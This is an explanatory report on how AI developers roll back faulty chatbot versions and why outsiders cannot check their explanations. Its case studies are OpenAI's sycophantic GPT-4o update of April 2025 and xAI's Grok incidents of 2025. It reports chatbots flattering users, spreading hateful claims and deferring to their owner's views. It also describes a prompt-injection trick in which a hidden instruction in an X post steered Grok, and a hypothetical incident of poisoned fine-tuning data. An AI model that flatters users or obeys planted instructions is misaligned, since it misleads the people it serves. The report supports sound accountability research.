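# Rolled-back AI models and developers' explanations that outsiders cannot check

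## What a rollback removes and what an explanation claims

A rollback replaces a deployed version of an AI system with an earlier one. Makers of ordinary software often do this too, but the faulty release usually survives on a customer's disk or in an archive, where people can still run it. A chatbot runs on its developer's own computers, so the public can no longer use the withdrawn version after a rollback. People outside the company then have to rely largely on the developer's root-cause account, which is its published explanation of what made the system misbehave. OpenAI and xAI both published such accounts in 2025.

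OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, finished releasing an update to its model GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million at the time. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and blamed a combination of training changes, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

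Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies publicly when users tag it on X, Musk's social network. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists its failures that year. In February Grok disclosed an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI engineer blamed a colleague. In May it answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI attributed to an unauthorized edit. In July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a code update that had brought back old instructions for 16 hours, in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

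### The layers of a deployed chatbot

Products such as ChatGPT and Grok have several layers, and a fault can occur in any of them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) groups the changes that developers make after release by whether they affect the model, the system around it, or the surface through which people reach it (for example, the chatbot app or the API, which programmers use). How much an outsider can examine after a rollback depends a good deal on which layer was changed.

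The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model itself. Training starts with a large amount of raw text, and post-training then shapes how the model answers. In OpenAI's description, the model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models, then goes through reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. One signal may score correctness, another safety, and another whether users liked the reply, and the developer decides how much each counts. Badly balanced signals leave the weights slightly different, with no faulty line of text to find, and nobody can read "flatter the user" in the numbers. After a rollback, the company holds those weights and the training records, if it keeps them. Outsiders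 have saved conversations but cannot run the withdrawn model unless the developer had released its weights for download.

The system prompt is easier to obtain. It consists of plain-language instructions that the developer places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. A faulty instruction is text, so copies of it can survive after the developer removes it. Users got the February instruction out of Grok by asking to see its reasoning, and in May xAI began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An outsider who has the text can give it to a model and see how the model responds. But the outsider has to trust the developer that the published text is the text in use, and the model behind it may have changed. Czopek notes that Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, one day after the Hitler posts.

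Software also fetches material at the time of the request, such as posts from X for Grok or stored information about the user (memory) for ChatGPT. Public posts may stay online, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) observe in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that the exact text the model received usually disappears with the request unless someone logged it. Memory is even harder for an outsider to reconstruct because it differs from user to user.

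The serving code routes each request, assembles the prompt, applies filters and runs the model. xAI said the July fault began in this layer, with a code change upstream of Grok that pulled in the old instructions. Once a developer reverses such a change, outsiders can examine its effects in saved replies but cannot examine the code. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends using change logs to check whether a recent update introduced a problem, but the company holds those logs.

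### How a rollback ends outside testing

A developer can keep an old version of a model available by publishing a snapshot, a fixed, dated version that programmers can call later. OpenAI lists three snapshots for GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and none from April 2025. The version inside ChatGPT had only a moving label, chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI described as pointing to whatever GPT-4o snapshot ChatGPT was using. While the flattering update ran, the label should have pointed to it. After the rollback, the label pointed to the update's predecessor, and OpenAI has since deprecated the label. The lack of an April snapshot directly affects research. Myra Cheng, whose team built a benchmark for sycophancy soon after the episode, explained in VentureBeat that the team had tested a GPT-4o from late 2024, which predated both the faulty update and the rollback.

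After a rollback, anyone who uses the product is talking to a different model under the same name. Conventional software avoids this confusion with version numbers and hashes (short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes). Chatbots mostly lack an equivalent. Abraham and Bucknall checked seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API, and none disclosed which dated snapshot was serving the chatbot. The label deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a current label, chat-latest, whose underlying snapshot the company will regularly update.

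Even a dated snapshot's configuration can change. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) analysed 69,600 answers to one fixed prompt across six OpenAI model names over two months, using fixed settings and a single account. OpenAI returned a code with each answer, meant to identify the configuration that produced it. The name with the fewest codes, a GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, had 37, and the general name gpt-4.1 had 223. OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, so outsiders cannot tell whether a new code reflects a change in behaviour or only new hardware.

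Testing a model from outside is also difficult because a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers. If a fault shows up in a fraction *p* of answers, the probability that *n* independent tries all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears in 2 per cent of answers, fifty tries will all miss it about 36 per cent of the time, and it takes roughly 150 tries to bring that chance below 5 per cent. A handful of polite replies after a rollback is therefore weak evidence that the fault is gone, and one alarming screenshot is little help in estimating how common it was.

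Chance and unannounced changes can also combine to affect a model's output. In October 2025, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science, and on the web version the scores for one prompt ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, with no announced change of version, they ranged from 70 to 75, while the same model through the API averaged 24.8 on both occasions. The natural explanation, which the study adopts, is a hidden change to the web configuration, but no xAI document confirms it.

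Outside tests therefore depend on timing. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tried Grok while the May fault was live. She posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about white genocide. Newsday (2025) reports that she thought someone had probably hard-coded the answers, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. By the next day the replies appeared to have stopped, and nobody could repeat her test.

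### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators by what they can access. White-box access covers the weights and training records. Grey-box access covers logs, prompts and deployment settings, but not the model's internals. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) instead use "grey-box" for a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Old logs and prompts are usually more useful than such a view for investigating an incident that is already over, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun's division fits rollbacks better.

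Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow one invented incident through all three levels of access. A financial firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and finally it triggers a transaction that nobody authorized. The model's provider, with white-box access, traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the data for fine-tuning, a kind of post-training. The firm, with grey-box access, can show that a suspicious document in the assistant's retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that its policy checks ran as configured, but it cannot look inside the model. A regulator with black-box access can establish that the assistant misbehaved systematically, but then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The regulator cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in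 what the model was reading. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the conclusions of the provider, the firm and the regulator as high, medium and low confidence respectively.

In the GPT-4o and Grok cases, the public was in roughly the same position as that regulator, but without any power to request documents. The weights and training data last longer than the other evidence, but they are also what the people who first notice the harm are least likely to be able to access.

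### Five claims in one explanation

Suppose the provider in this story now publishes an explanation: a contractor slipped promotional examples into the training data in return for a bribe, the model learned from them to push the product, the company has retrained the model, and the problem is gone. This explanation contains five claims, and evidence for one may not support the next.

1. *Someone made a change.* Dated copies of the training data from before and after would settle this.
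2. *The change produced the behaviour.* The test is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to see which one produces the effect. Here the provider would train the model again without the examples, keep everything else the same, and count how often it recommends the product.
3. *Nothing else contributed much.* This takes the same experiment on every other serious candidate, separately and in combination.
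4. *A certain person or motive lay behind it.* Access logs, messages and testimony bear on this. Tests of the model do not, because the same examples have the same effect whether the contractor acted from greed, from carelessness or on orders.
5. *The fix removed the fault.* Anyone who can use the current version can test this, given enough tries.

Companies do not always make all five claims. xAI called the May edit unauthorized but did not say who had made it, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out, so outsiders had little to check on the fourth claim.

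A sincere investigator can most easily get the third claim wrong. Suppose the financial assistant pushes the product in 1 conversation out of 100 with neither the promotional examples nor the suspicious document, 1 with the document alone, 5 with the examples alone, and 40 with both. The provider removes the examples, sees the rate fall from 40 to 1, and announces that it has found the cause. Had it removed the document first, the rate would have fallen from 40 to 5, and the announcement might have named the document instead. Both experiments are sound, but each announcement would omit one of the two factors that together produced the high rate. OpenAI suspected an interaction of this general kind in April. It thought several changes that had each looked beneficial individually may have made the model sycophantic when combined.

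A rollback undoes every difference between two versions at once. If the behaviour then stops, at least one of those differences was probably necessary for it, but the rollback cannot show which. The April update combined new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI had also changed the system prompt the night before the full rollback began, so the improvement that users noticed had at least two sources.

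Experiments on other models have a related limit. They can establish a possible cause of a behaviour, but not that it was the actual cause in a particular incident. An outsider who adds a rude instruction to a surviving model and gets rude answers has found one possible cause of rudeness, but a skewed reward signal or a thread full of rude posts could also produce it. Identifying the instruction as the actual cause requires records from the time which show that it was in force when the answers appeared and that rival causes were absent or too weak. The task is easier for investigators with white-box access, but still not trivial. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that techniques for tracing behaviour back to training data are often approximate in large models, and that investigators should treat the results as indicators of a cause, not proof.

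The provider's statement is false if the training data never contained the examples, or if they made no difference. If both the examples and the document mattered, the statement is true but incomplete, and someone who cleans only the training data leaves part of the problem in the retrieval store. The dispute over Grok in July looks more like the second case. xAI blamed a faulty system prompt rather than the language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Experts told Czopek that Grok's training and the material it drew on had likely played a role as well as its instructions. xAI may have been right that the prompt was a cause but wrong to rule out the model. Lines that told Grok not to fear giving offence may well have set off the posts, while a model with different training might have responded to the same lines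 with only mild sarcasm.

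## What OpenAI and xAI said had gone wrong

OpenAI published two explanations of the GPT-4o update a few days apart, and the second was more detailed and less certain. xAI explained each Grok incident separately, mostly in posts on X, and in July its explanation changed several times in a week. Both companies withheld most of the records outsiders would need to check these explanations. Outsiders can still compare the explanations, including their wording and the times they give, with each other and with what reporters saw.

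### OpenAI's two posts

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday, according to the timeline it published on 2 May. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the next two days. By Sunday 27 April they saw that the model was not behaving as expected, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage quickly. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The update was in general use for about three days before the rollback started, the last few hours under the changed system prompt. During the rollback, some users presumably had the old version and others the new one, so the date of a conversation from 28 or 29 April is not enough to identify which version produced it.

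OpenAI published its first post after withdrawing the update. It said it had wanted to make ChatGPT's default personality feel more intuitive and effective, but had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, it said, the model had drifted towards answers that were supportive but disingenuous. OpenAI did not hedge this explanation, but it also did not say what the short-term feedback was, how it entered training, or how much more weight it carried than before, so nobody could have designed an experiment to test the explanation.

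The second post was more specific, naming the reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check. It believed the update's changes had together weakened that signal's influence, and that the clicks, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, had likely added to the shift toward sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9, and training favours the answer with the higher total. If the thumbs signal counts half as much as the primary one, the candid answer gets 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0 and the flattering one gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so training still favours the candid answer. Suppose a separate change makes the primary signal slightly more lenient, so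 that it gives the flattering answer 0.6. Without the thumbs signal, that change is harmless too, since 0.8 is still higher than 0.6. With both changes, the flattering answer gets 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.05 and training favours it, even though someone who tested each change separately would have approved both.

OpenAI published no weights or scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether anything like this happened in April. The mechanism also fits the thumbs signal better than it fits the other changes. OpenAI did not explain how fresher data would weaken a reward signal. It said about memory only that the feature makes sycophancy worse in some cases, and that OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

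OpenAI stated only one part of its causal explanation as fact, that the update had introduced the new signal. It qualified the rest with "we believe", "likely" and "may have played a part", called its conclusions an "early assessment", and said it was still working "to fully understand what went wrong". This caution was reasonable, since four days after the rollback began OpenAI may not have had time to run ablations on each change. But it did not say whether it intended to run them, and it did not promise to publish a final assessment.

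The two posts are compatible if "short-term feedback" meant the thumbs signal, which seems likely, but the first gives a single cause and the second at least three. In the first, OpenAI described learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as something it does in general, while in the second it described the reward signal based on that feedback as new. OpenAI may have used the feedback for something else before, such as choosing training examples, but neither post makes this clear. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised in a blog post of 2 May that OpenAI apparently had not used the feedback as a reward signal before, since it had been collecting it for a couple of years. He had found the first post "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails.

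### What OpenAI admitted about its testing

OpenAI was more open about why it had missed the problem. Before a release, it runs the model on fixed sets of test questions, asks experienced staff to talk with it, and checks it for safety. It then runs an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of users on the old one. In April the model generally did well on the fixed questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the staff who tested it said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but some were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, though staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

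OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI followed the user data despite the testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The good A/B result deserves less weight than OpenAI gave it at the time. The company judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and it had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. The model would therefore tend to score well on clicks whether it had become more useful or only more flattering. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals, but did not mention this overlap between training and testing.

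OpenAI had little to gain by inventing such embarrassing admissions, which is some reason to believe them. They explain how a sycophantic model reached the public, but they give much less support to OpenAI's account of how it became sycophantic. The same gaps in testing would have let through a model made sycophantic by memory, fresher data or something OpenAI did not list.

In its first post, OpenAI promised to adjust its training and system prompts against sycophancy, give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, widen its evaluations, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of default personalities. In the second, it said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat problems of behaviour, including personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also said that some releases would go through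 an opt-in "alpha" phase and that it would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, with their known limitations. Outsiders can see whether OpenAI offers a choice of personalities or publishes release notes, but not whether a tester's misgivings stop a launch, the promise that would have mattered most in April.

### February 2025: an employee's prompt change

Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump became public within days of Grok 3's release. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) collected xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin's posts in response. He wrote that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", believing it would help. He said the employee, whom he did not name, had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to Babuschkin, xAI reversed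 the change as soon as people pointed it out, and "Elon was not involved at any point". He added that the system was working as it should and that he was glad xAI kept its prompts open.

The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) gives a slightly different version, in which xAI's review process missed the change before a larger update went live. The two versions can both be true, for example if a colleague approved a large batch of edits without reading every line. But xAI released no record of the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the employee consulted nobody or the reviewers failed to catch the change. The Decoder also doubted Babuschkin's claim of openness, because the prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this line only kept the prompt from appearing in answers by accident.

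Outsiders could check the first part of this account because they had the text of the instruction. An instruction to ignore certain sources is also an obvious cause of answers that ignore them. Outsiders had only Babuschkin's word for the employee's motive and Musk's lack of involvement.

The reversal may not have restored the old answers permanently. When The Decoder asked in April who spread the most misinformation on X, Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk and Trump, even when the reporter rephrased the question. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) later noted that, according to xAI, the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected a less visible form of control, such as further training of the model. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about such controls. The February account could be entirely true and the later shift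 could have a separate cause, but restoring the prompt did not guarantee that the old behaviour would last.

xAI gave even less explanation for another fault from the same month. Grok told users that Trump or Musk deserved the death penalty, which Babuschkin called a "really terrible and bad failure". xAI added an instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases, and said it would fix the fault permanently once it had identified the root cause. Neither Nolan nor The Decoder reports what the cause was.

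### May 2025: an unauthorized edit

On the evening of 15 May, California time, xAI explained Grok's remarks about "white genocide" in a statement, which VentureBeat printed. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 AM on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and, according to xAI, violated its internal policies and core values. The company said that whoever made the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, and that it had investigated thoroughly. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that xAI had reversed the change.

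xAI did not give the text of the change, the name or position of the person responsible, or any explanation of how that person got round the review. Nor did it say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out. VentureBeat could not tell whether the edit was a political stunt, a statement by a disgruntled employee or a failed experiment.

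xAI gave the time of the edit as 3:15 AM PST (Pacific Standard Time), but California is on daylight time in May, so this would strictly be 4:15 AM there. The company probably meant local time, and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* read it that way when considering whether Musk was behind the edit. People had joked about how late he stays up, but he was in the Middle East with Trump, where it was early afternoon. Gizmodo still suspected him because, the day before the incident, he had shared a post claiming that rows of white crosses in South Africa each stood for a murdered white farmer, and Grok had told users that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Gizmodo admitted that it had no proof and that employees might have wanted to tilt Grok in their boss's favour. xAI released no access log that could show who was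 responsible.

xAI gave no time for the end of the change, and this gap matters more than the hour's ambiguity at the start. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. If the edit was still in force, it might explain that answer as well. If xAI had already removed it, something else must. By 19 May, The Decoder reported, xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected.

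In the statement, xAI promised to start publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub immediately, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to bad ones that its automated systems missed. Outsiders can see only whether it kept the first promise. Babuschkin had already described in February an employee who changed the prompt without asking anyone, but the posts that Nolan quotes do not mention any new safeguard. Three months later, someone got past the review process. Whether this was the first time depends on which version of the February story is right.

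### July 2025: five explanations in five days

In July xAI and Musk blamed different parts of the system in turn. On Tuesday 8 July, as the posts praising Hitler spread, xAI said on the Grok account that it was removing them and had taken action to block hate speech before Grok posts. According to CBS News, it added that X's users helped it to "update the model where training could be improved", which suggests a fault in training. On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This put part of the blame on users, although The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* notes that some of the antisemitic comments appeared without any clear prompting. Later, according to PC Gamer, he blamed "a system prompt regression", meaning that a change had made Grok's instructions worse.

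xAI's fullest explanation appeared in the night between Friday 11 and Saturday 12 July. The company posted it through the Grok account, which normally carries the chatbot's own replies, so readers had to work out who was speaking. *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) judged it to be an official statement and not the chatbot's own output.

At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI said, it had updated some code upstream of the Grok bot. The update had unintentionally added a set of deprecated instructions, ones the company had retired, to what Grok received. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 PM. The thread included the retired instructions, eleven in all, and xAI said that "multiple ablations and experiments" had traced the behaviour to three of them:

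- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- One told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its response.
- One told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already contained.

xAI said these lines had in some circumstances led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its core values, and had also led it to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

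This is the most specific causal claim in any of the statements, and the only one for which either company reported an experiment. It is also plausible, since a bot that tries to match the tone of a hateful thread will probably write something hateful. But xAI called the three lines the "main culprits" without publishing the results. It did not say how often Grok produced hateful replies with all eleven instructions in place, how often it did so with the three removed, or how many posts and attempts the tests covered. The three lines would account for nearly all of the problem if removing them cut the rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but for less than half of it if the rate fell only to 6 per cent. xAI's thread also quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context", but none of the eleven contains those words.

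Tests of this kind could not support xAI's further statement that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". Removing lines of text without changing the model shows only what those lines do in that model. To find out whether the model contributed, xAI would have had to give the same lines to other models and compare the replies. Perhaps xAI meant only that nobody had altered the model that night. Its claim that no other service built on Grok's models was affected fits this narrow reading. KEYT reported that people could still talk to Grok in a private tab after the shutdown, which also fits.

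If xAI meant that the model played no part, Musk contradicted it almost at once. In a 12 July post that Maginative (2025) reproduces, he complained that keeping Grok away from both political extremes was surprisingly hard. He said he had spent several hours trying to fix this through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the large trained model underneath the product. Musk was describing a general tendency, though, rather than the events of one night.

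Most of July's explanations could describe parts of the same failure. A code update brought back old instructions for Grok to match the mood of a thread, users set that mood, and training determined how far Grok would go along with it. If so, each statement was incomplete, and a reader who relied on any one of them would have blamed only one of several causes.

### Checking the July times

The times in the thread are consistent. xAI gave the duration as 16 hours, and 11 PM to 3:13 PM is 16 hours and 13 minutes. KEYT and Engadget both reported that the shutdown happened on Tuesday evening, which also fits, since 3:13 PM in California is 6:13 PM in New York.

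They fit less well with what Grok had posted before the code update. Fast Company (2025) describes a Saturday exchange in which Grok complained of "anti-white stereotypes" in Hollywood and, when a user asked which group was behind them, pointed to "Jewish executives". The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* recounts the same exchange and cites a Gizmodo report from Sunday 6 July, so the Saturday was almost certainly 5 July, about two days before the update. The Daily Dot (2025) reports that users were also sharing other strange replies dating back to 5 July.

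These early replies were much milder than praise for Hitler, and the one about Hollywood answered a leading question. They do not show that xAI got the start time wrong, but if that time is right, Grok could produce an antisemitic trope without the revived instructions. The instructions may still have made its replies far worse on 8 July.

xAI's thread omits a second change to the prompt. Fortune (2025) reported this change, citing Lucas Hansen, a programmer and cofounder of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI's capabilities and dangers. Hansen said that on Monday 7 July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. These instructions were in the published prompt, separate from the revived lines. The Decoder cites a report in The Verge that xAI removed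 the sentence about politically incorrect claims on Tuesday night.

Two sets of instructions that pushed in a similar direction were therefore probably in force on 8 July. xAI withdrew the revived set and at least part of the published one. Its ablations could separate the effects of the two sets only if they covered both. Hansen's Monday change cannot explain the replies of 5 July. Those replies came a day after Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", without saying how.

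xAI said it had deleted the retired instructions and restructured the system. It had then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, to confirm that the problem was gone. It also reported new monitoring tools and pre-release checks, and promised to publish the bot's new prompt. The timeline is awkward for one of its earlier promises. The update went live at 11 PM, staff noticed the replies the next morning, and they switched the bot off at 3:13 PM, at least three hours after noticing. In May xAI had announced a team that would watch Grok around the clock so that it could respond faster. It did not explain what that team did during those hours.

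On 15 July xAI described two more faults, in Grok 4, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Grok 4 has no surname, so when a user asked for one it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked what it thought about a topic, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt in response, and The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quoted the new text. By then the name "MechaHitler" had two known causes, retired instructions and search results, so a screenshot of it without a date and a model version could have come from either.

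### November 2025: "adversarial prompting"

Musk gave another such explanation on 20 November 2025, after Grok began praising him extravagantly. It had called him a better film star than Tom Cruise and the greatest person in modern history, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. MobileSyrup (2025) reported that when people questioned his fighting skills, Grok replied that he had done judo, full-contact karate and no-rules street fighting in his youth. Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into "saying absurdly positive things about me". The term means wording a request to trick a model into giving an answer it would not normally give.

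Musk did not mention any change by xAI and said that users had manipulated Grok, as he did at first in July. His explanation is easier to check than most of the others, because people asked Grok many of the questions in public, and a trick should be visible in the wording. Engadget found the questions seemingly straightforward and noted that Musk had not explained what was adversarial about them. That counts against his account, though earlier posts in a thread can influence the answer to a plain question. xAI also appeared to be deleting the more embarrassing replies, which makes it harder to match questions with answers. Even if some users did manipulate Grok, Musk did not explain why this was so easy when the questions were about him.

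### The statements sorted by claim

The table below sorts these statements under the five claims an explanation can contain. "Stated" means that a company or its representative made the claim without qualification, and "hedged" means that they qualified it. The last row covers only what the statements included about a final report.

| | OpenAI, April–May 2025 | xAI, February 2025 | xAI, May 2025 | xAI, July 2025 | Musk, November 2025 |
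|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone made a change | Stated: a new reward signal from thumbs clicks, plus changes to memory, data and more | Stated: an employee edited the prompt | Stated: someone edited the prompt at about 3:15 AM on 14 May | Stated: a code update revived retired instructions for 16 hours | No change named |
| 2. The change produced the behaviour | Hedged: the changes "may have played a part" | Stated | Stated | Stated: ablations picked out three lines | Stated, but of users' prompts, not of a change |
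| 3. Nothing else contributed much | Not claimed: several causes, and an open-ended list | Not addressed | Not addressed | Stated in part: "independent of the underlying language model"; Musk also blamed the model | Not addressed |
| 4. A certain person or motive lay behind it | No person named; the aim was a more intuitive personality | Stated: a former OpenAI employee who meant to help; Musk not involved | Stated: "unauthorized"; no person or motive given | Stated: unintended; no person named | Stated: manipulation by unnamed users |
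| 5. The fix removed the fault | Stated: the restored version is more balanced | Stated: xAI reversed the edit | Stated: xAI reversed the edit, at a time not given | Stated: xAI deleted the lines and simulated the problem threads | No fix described |
| Left unsaid | Full list of changes, reward weights, test scores, any ablation results | Employee's name, review record | Name, text of the edit, how the person bypassed review | Code diff, ablation results, role of the other prompt change | Which prompts were adversarial, and whether xAI had changed anything |
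| Final report | "Early assessment"; no final report promised | None promised | "Thorough investigation" claimed; no report promised | Thread presented as the result of an investigation; no fuller report promised | None promised |

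## Saved replies, published prompts and the chatbots' own explanations

After a rollback, outsiders still have whatever people copied while the faulty version was running. Users saved replies from ChatGPT and Grok, and a few got the chatbots to print their system prompts. xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025. Outsiders can use this material to check parts of the companies' accounts, but it can also mislead them about the cause, as it did for several days with GPT-4o.

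### What a saved reply can show

Anyone can read a reply that is still online under Grok's account and see when it was posted and which thread it answered. Few of the important replies from May lasted. The Daily Beast (2025) reported that most of the "white genocide" posts were gone by Wednesday afternoon, though several users had shared screenshots. Landymore, in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* (2025), could not verify all the screenshots circulating. He added that X appeared to have suspended one of the first users to get a "confession" out of Grok.

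There are good reasons to take such posts down, but outsiders then cannot compare a screenshot with the original. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser before taking a screenshot. In February Musk posted an image that appeared to show Grok giving a very hostile opinion of The Information, a technology news site. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?* (2025), recalled that this image had helped prompt him to warn about Musk's plans for Grok. By May he suspected that Musk had faked it.

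A genuine screenshot can also mislead, because it can leave out text that the model received. In February 2025 Willison described a trick by Fabian Stelzer, who posted a made-up word on X with an instruction in decorative characters. Grok searched X when answering questions, so a prompt containing that word led it to the post, and it replied with a haiku about an AI product called glif. Someone who saw only the haiku might have blamed xAI. The blogger Zvi warned in *No, Grok, No* (2025) that messages to Grok can also contain invisible instructions, so any of July's shocking screenshots may be more engineered than it looks.

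Saved replies show that Grok could produce offensive posts, but not how often it did, because people choose which replies to share. Suppose Grok writes a million replies in a day and one in 10,000 praises Hitler. Users can collect 100 screenshots, and someone who reads a dozen of them in the news cannot tell this rate from one ten times higher. Zvi agreed that the July examples were cherry-picked, but thought it was right to judge a product by such examples when anyone can provoke it as often as they like. He also noted that Grok was still giving answers Musk's supporters would have disliked, for example that Trump had gutted the National Weather Service and that people had died as a result.

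ChatGPT conversations are private, so the public record of the April update consists of what users chose to share. Willison's favourite example was a Reddit post in which GPT-4o called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius. The user also shared the prompt, so other people could send the same words to the restored version. But they could not reproduce anything ChatGPT might have stored about that user.

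### May 2025: where the instruction entered

Selection is a smaller worry for the May replies, because many users had asked about something unrelated. One person tagged Grok under a video of a piglet with her blankets and wrote only "@grok analysis". *Elon Musk’s Unhinged Grok AI Is Rambling About “White Genocide”* (Dupré, 2025) printed the answer, which was entirely about South Africa. When the user objected, Grok's next reply contained an apology for the mix-up and then more about South Africa.

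404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) presents two computer scientists' views on what could have caused this. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta thought xAI was adding text about white genocide before users' messages. He argued that a subtler change to the weights would have taken much longer and affected only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but thought xAI might instead have overdone a round of fine-tuning or deliberately tweaked the model around one concept.

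Anthropic had changed a model's internals in 2024 to make "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its chatbot that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Platformer, the company found the parts of the network that represented the bridge and amplified them. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Changes inside a model can therefore affect answers to unrelated questions, so Guzdial's argument from relevance is weak. His argument from speed is better, because Grok's fault came and went within a day, and editing a few lines of text is by far the easiest way to introduce and remove a fault that quickly.

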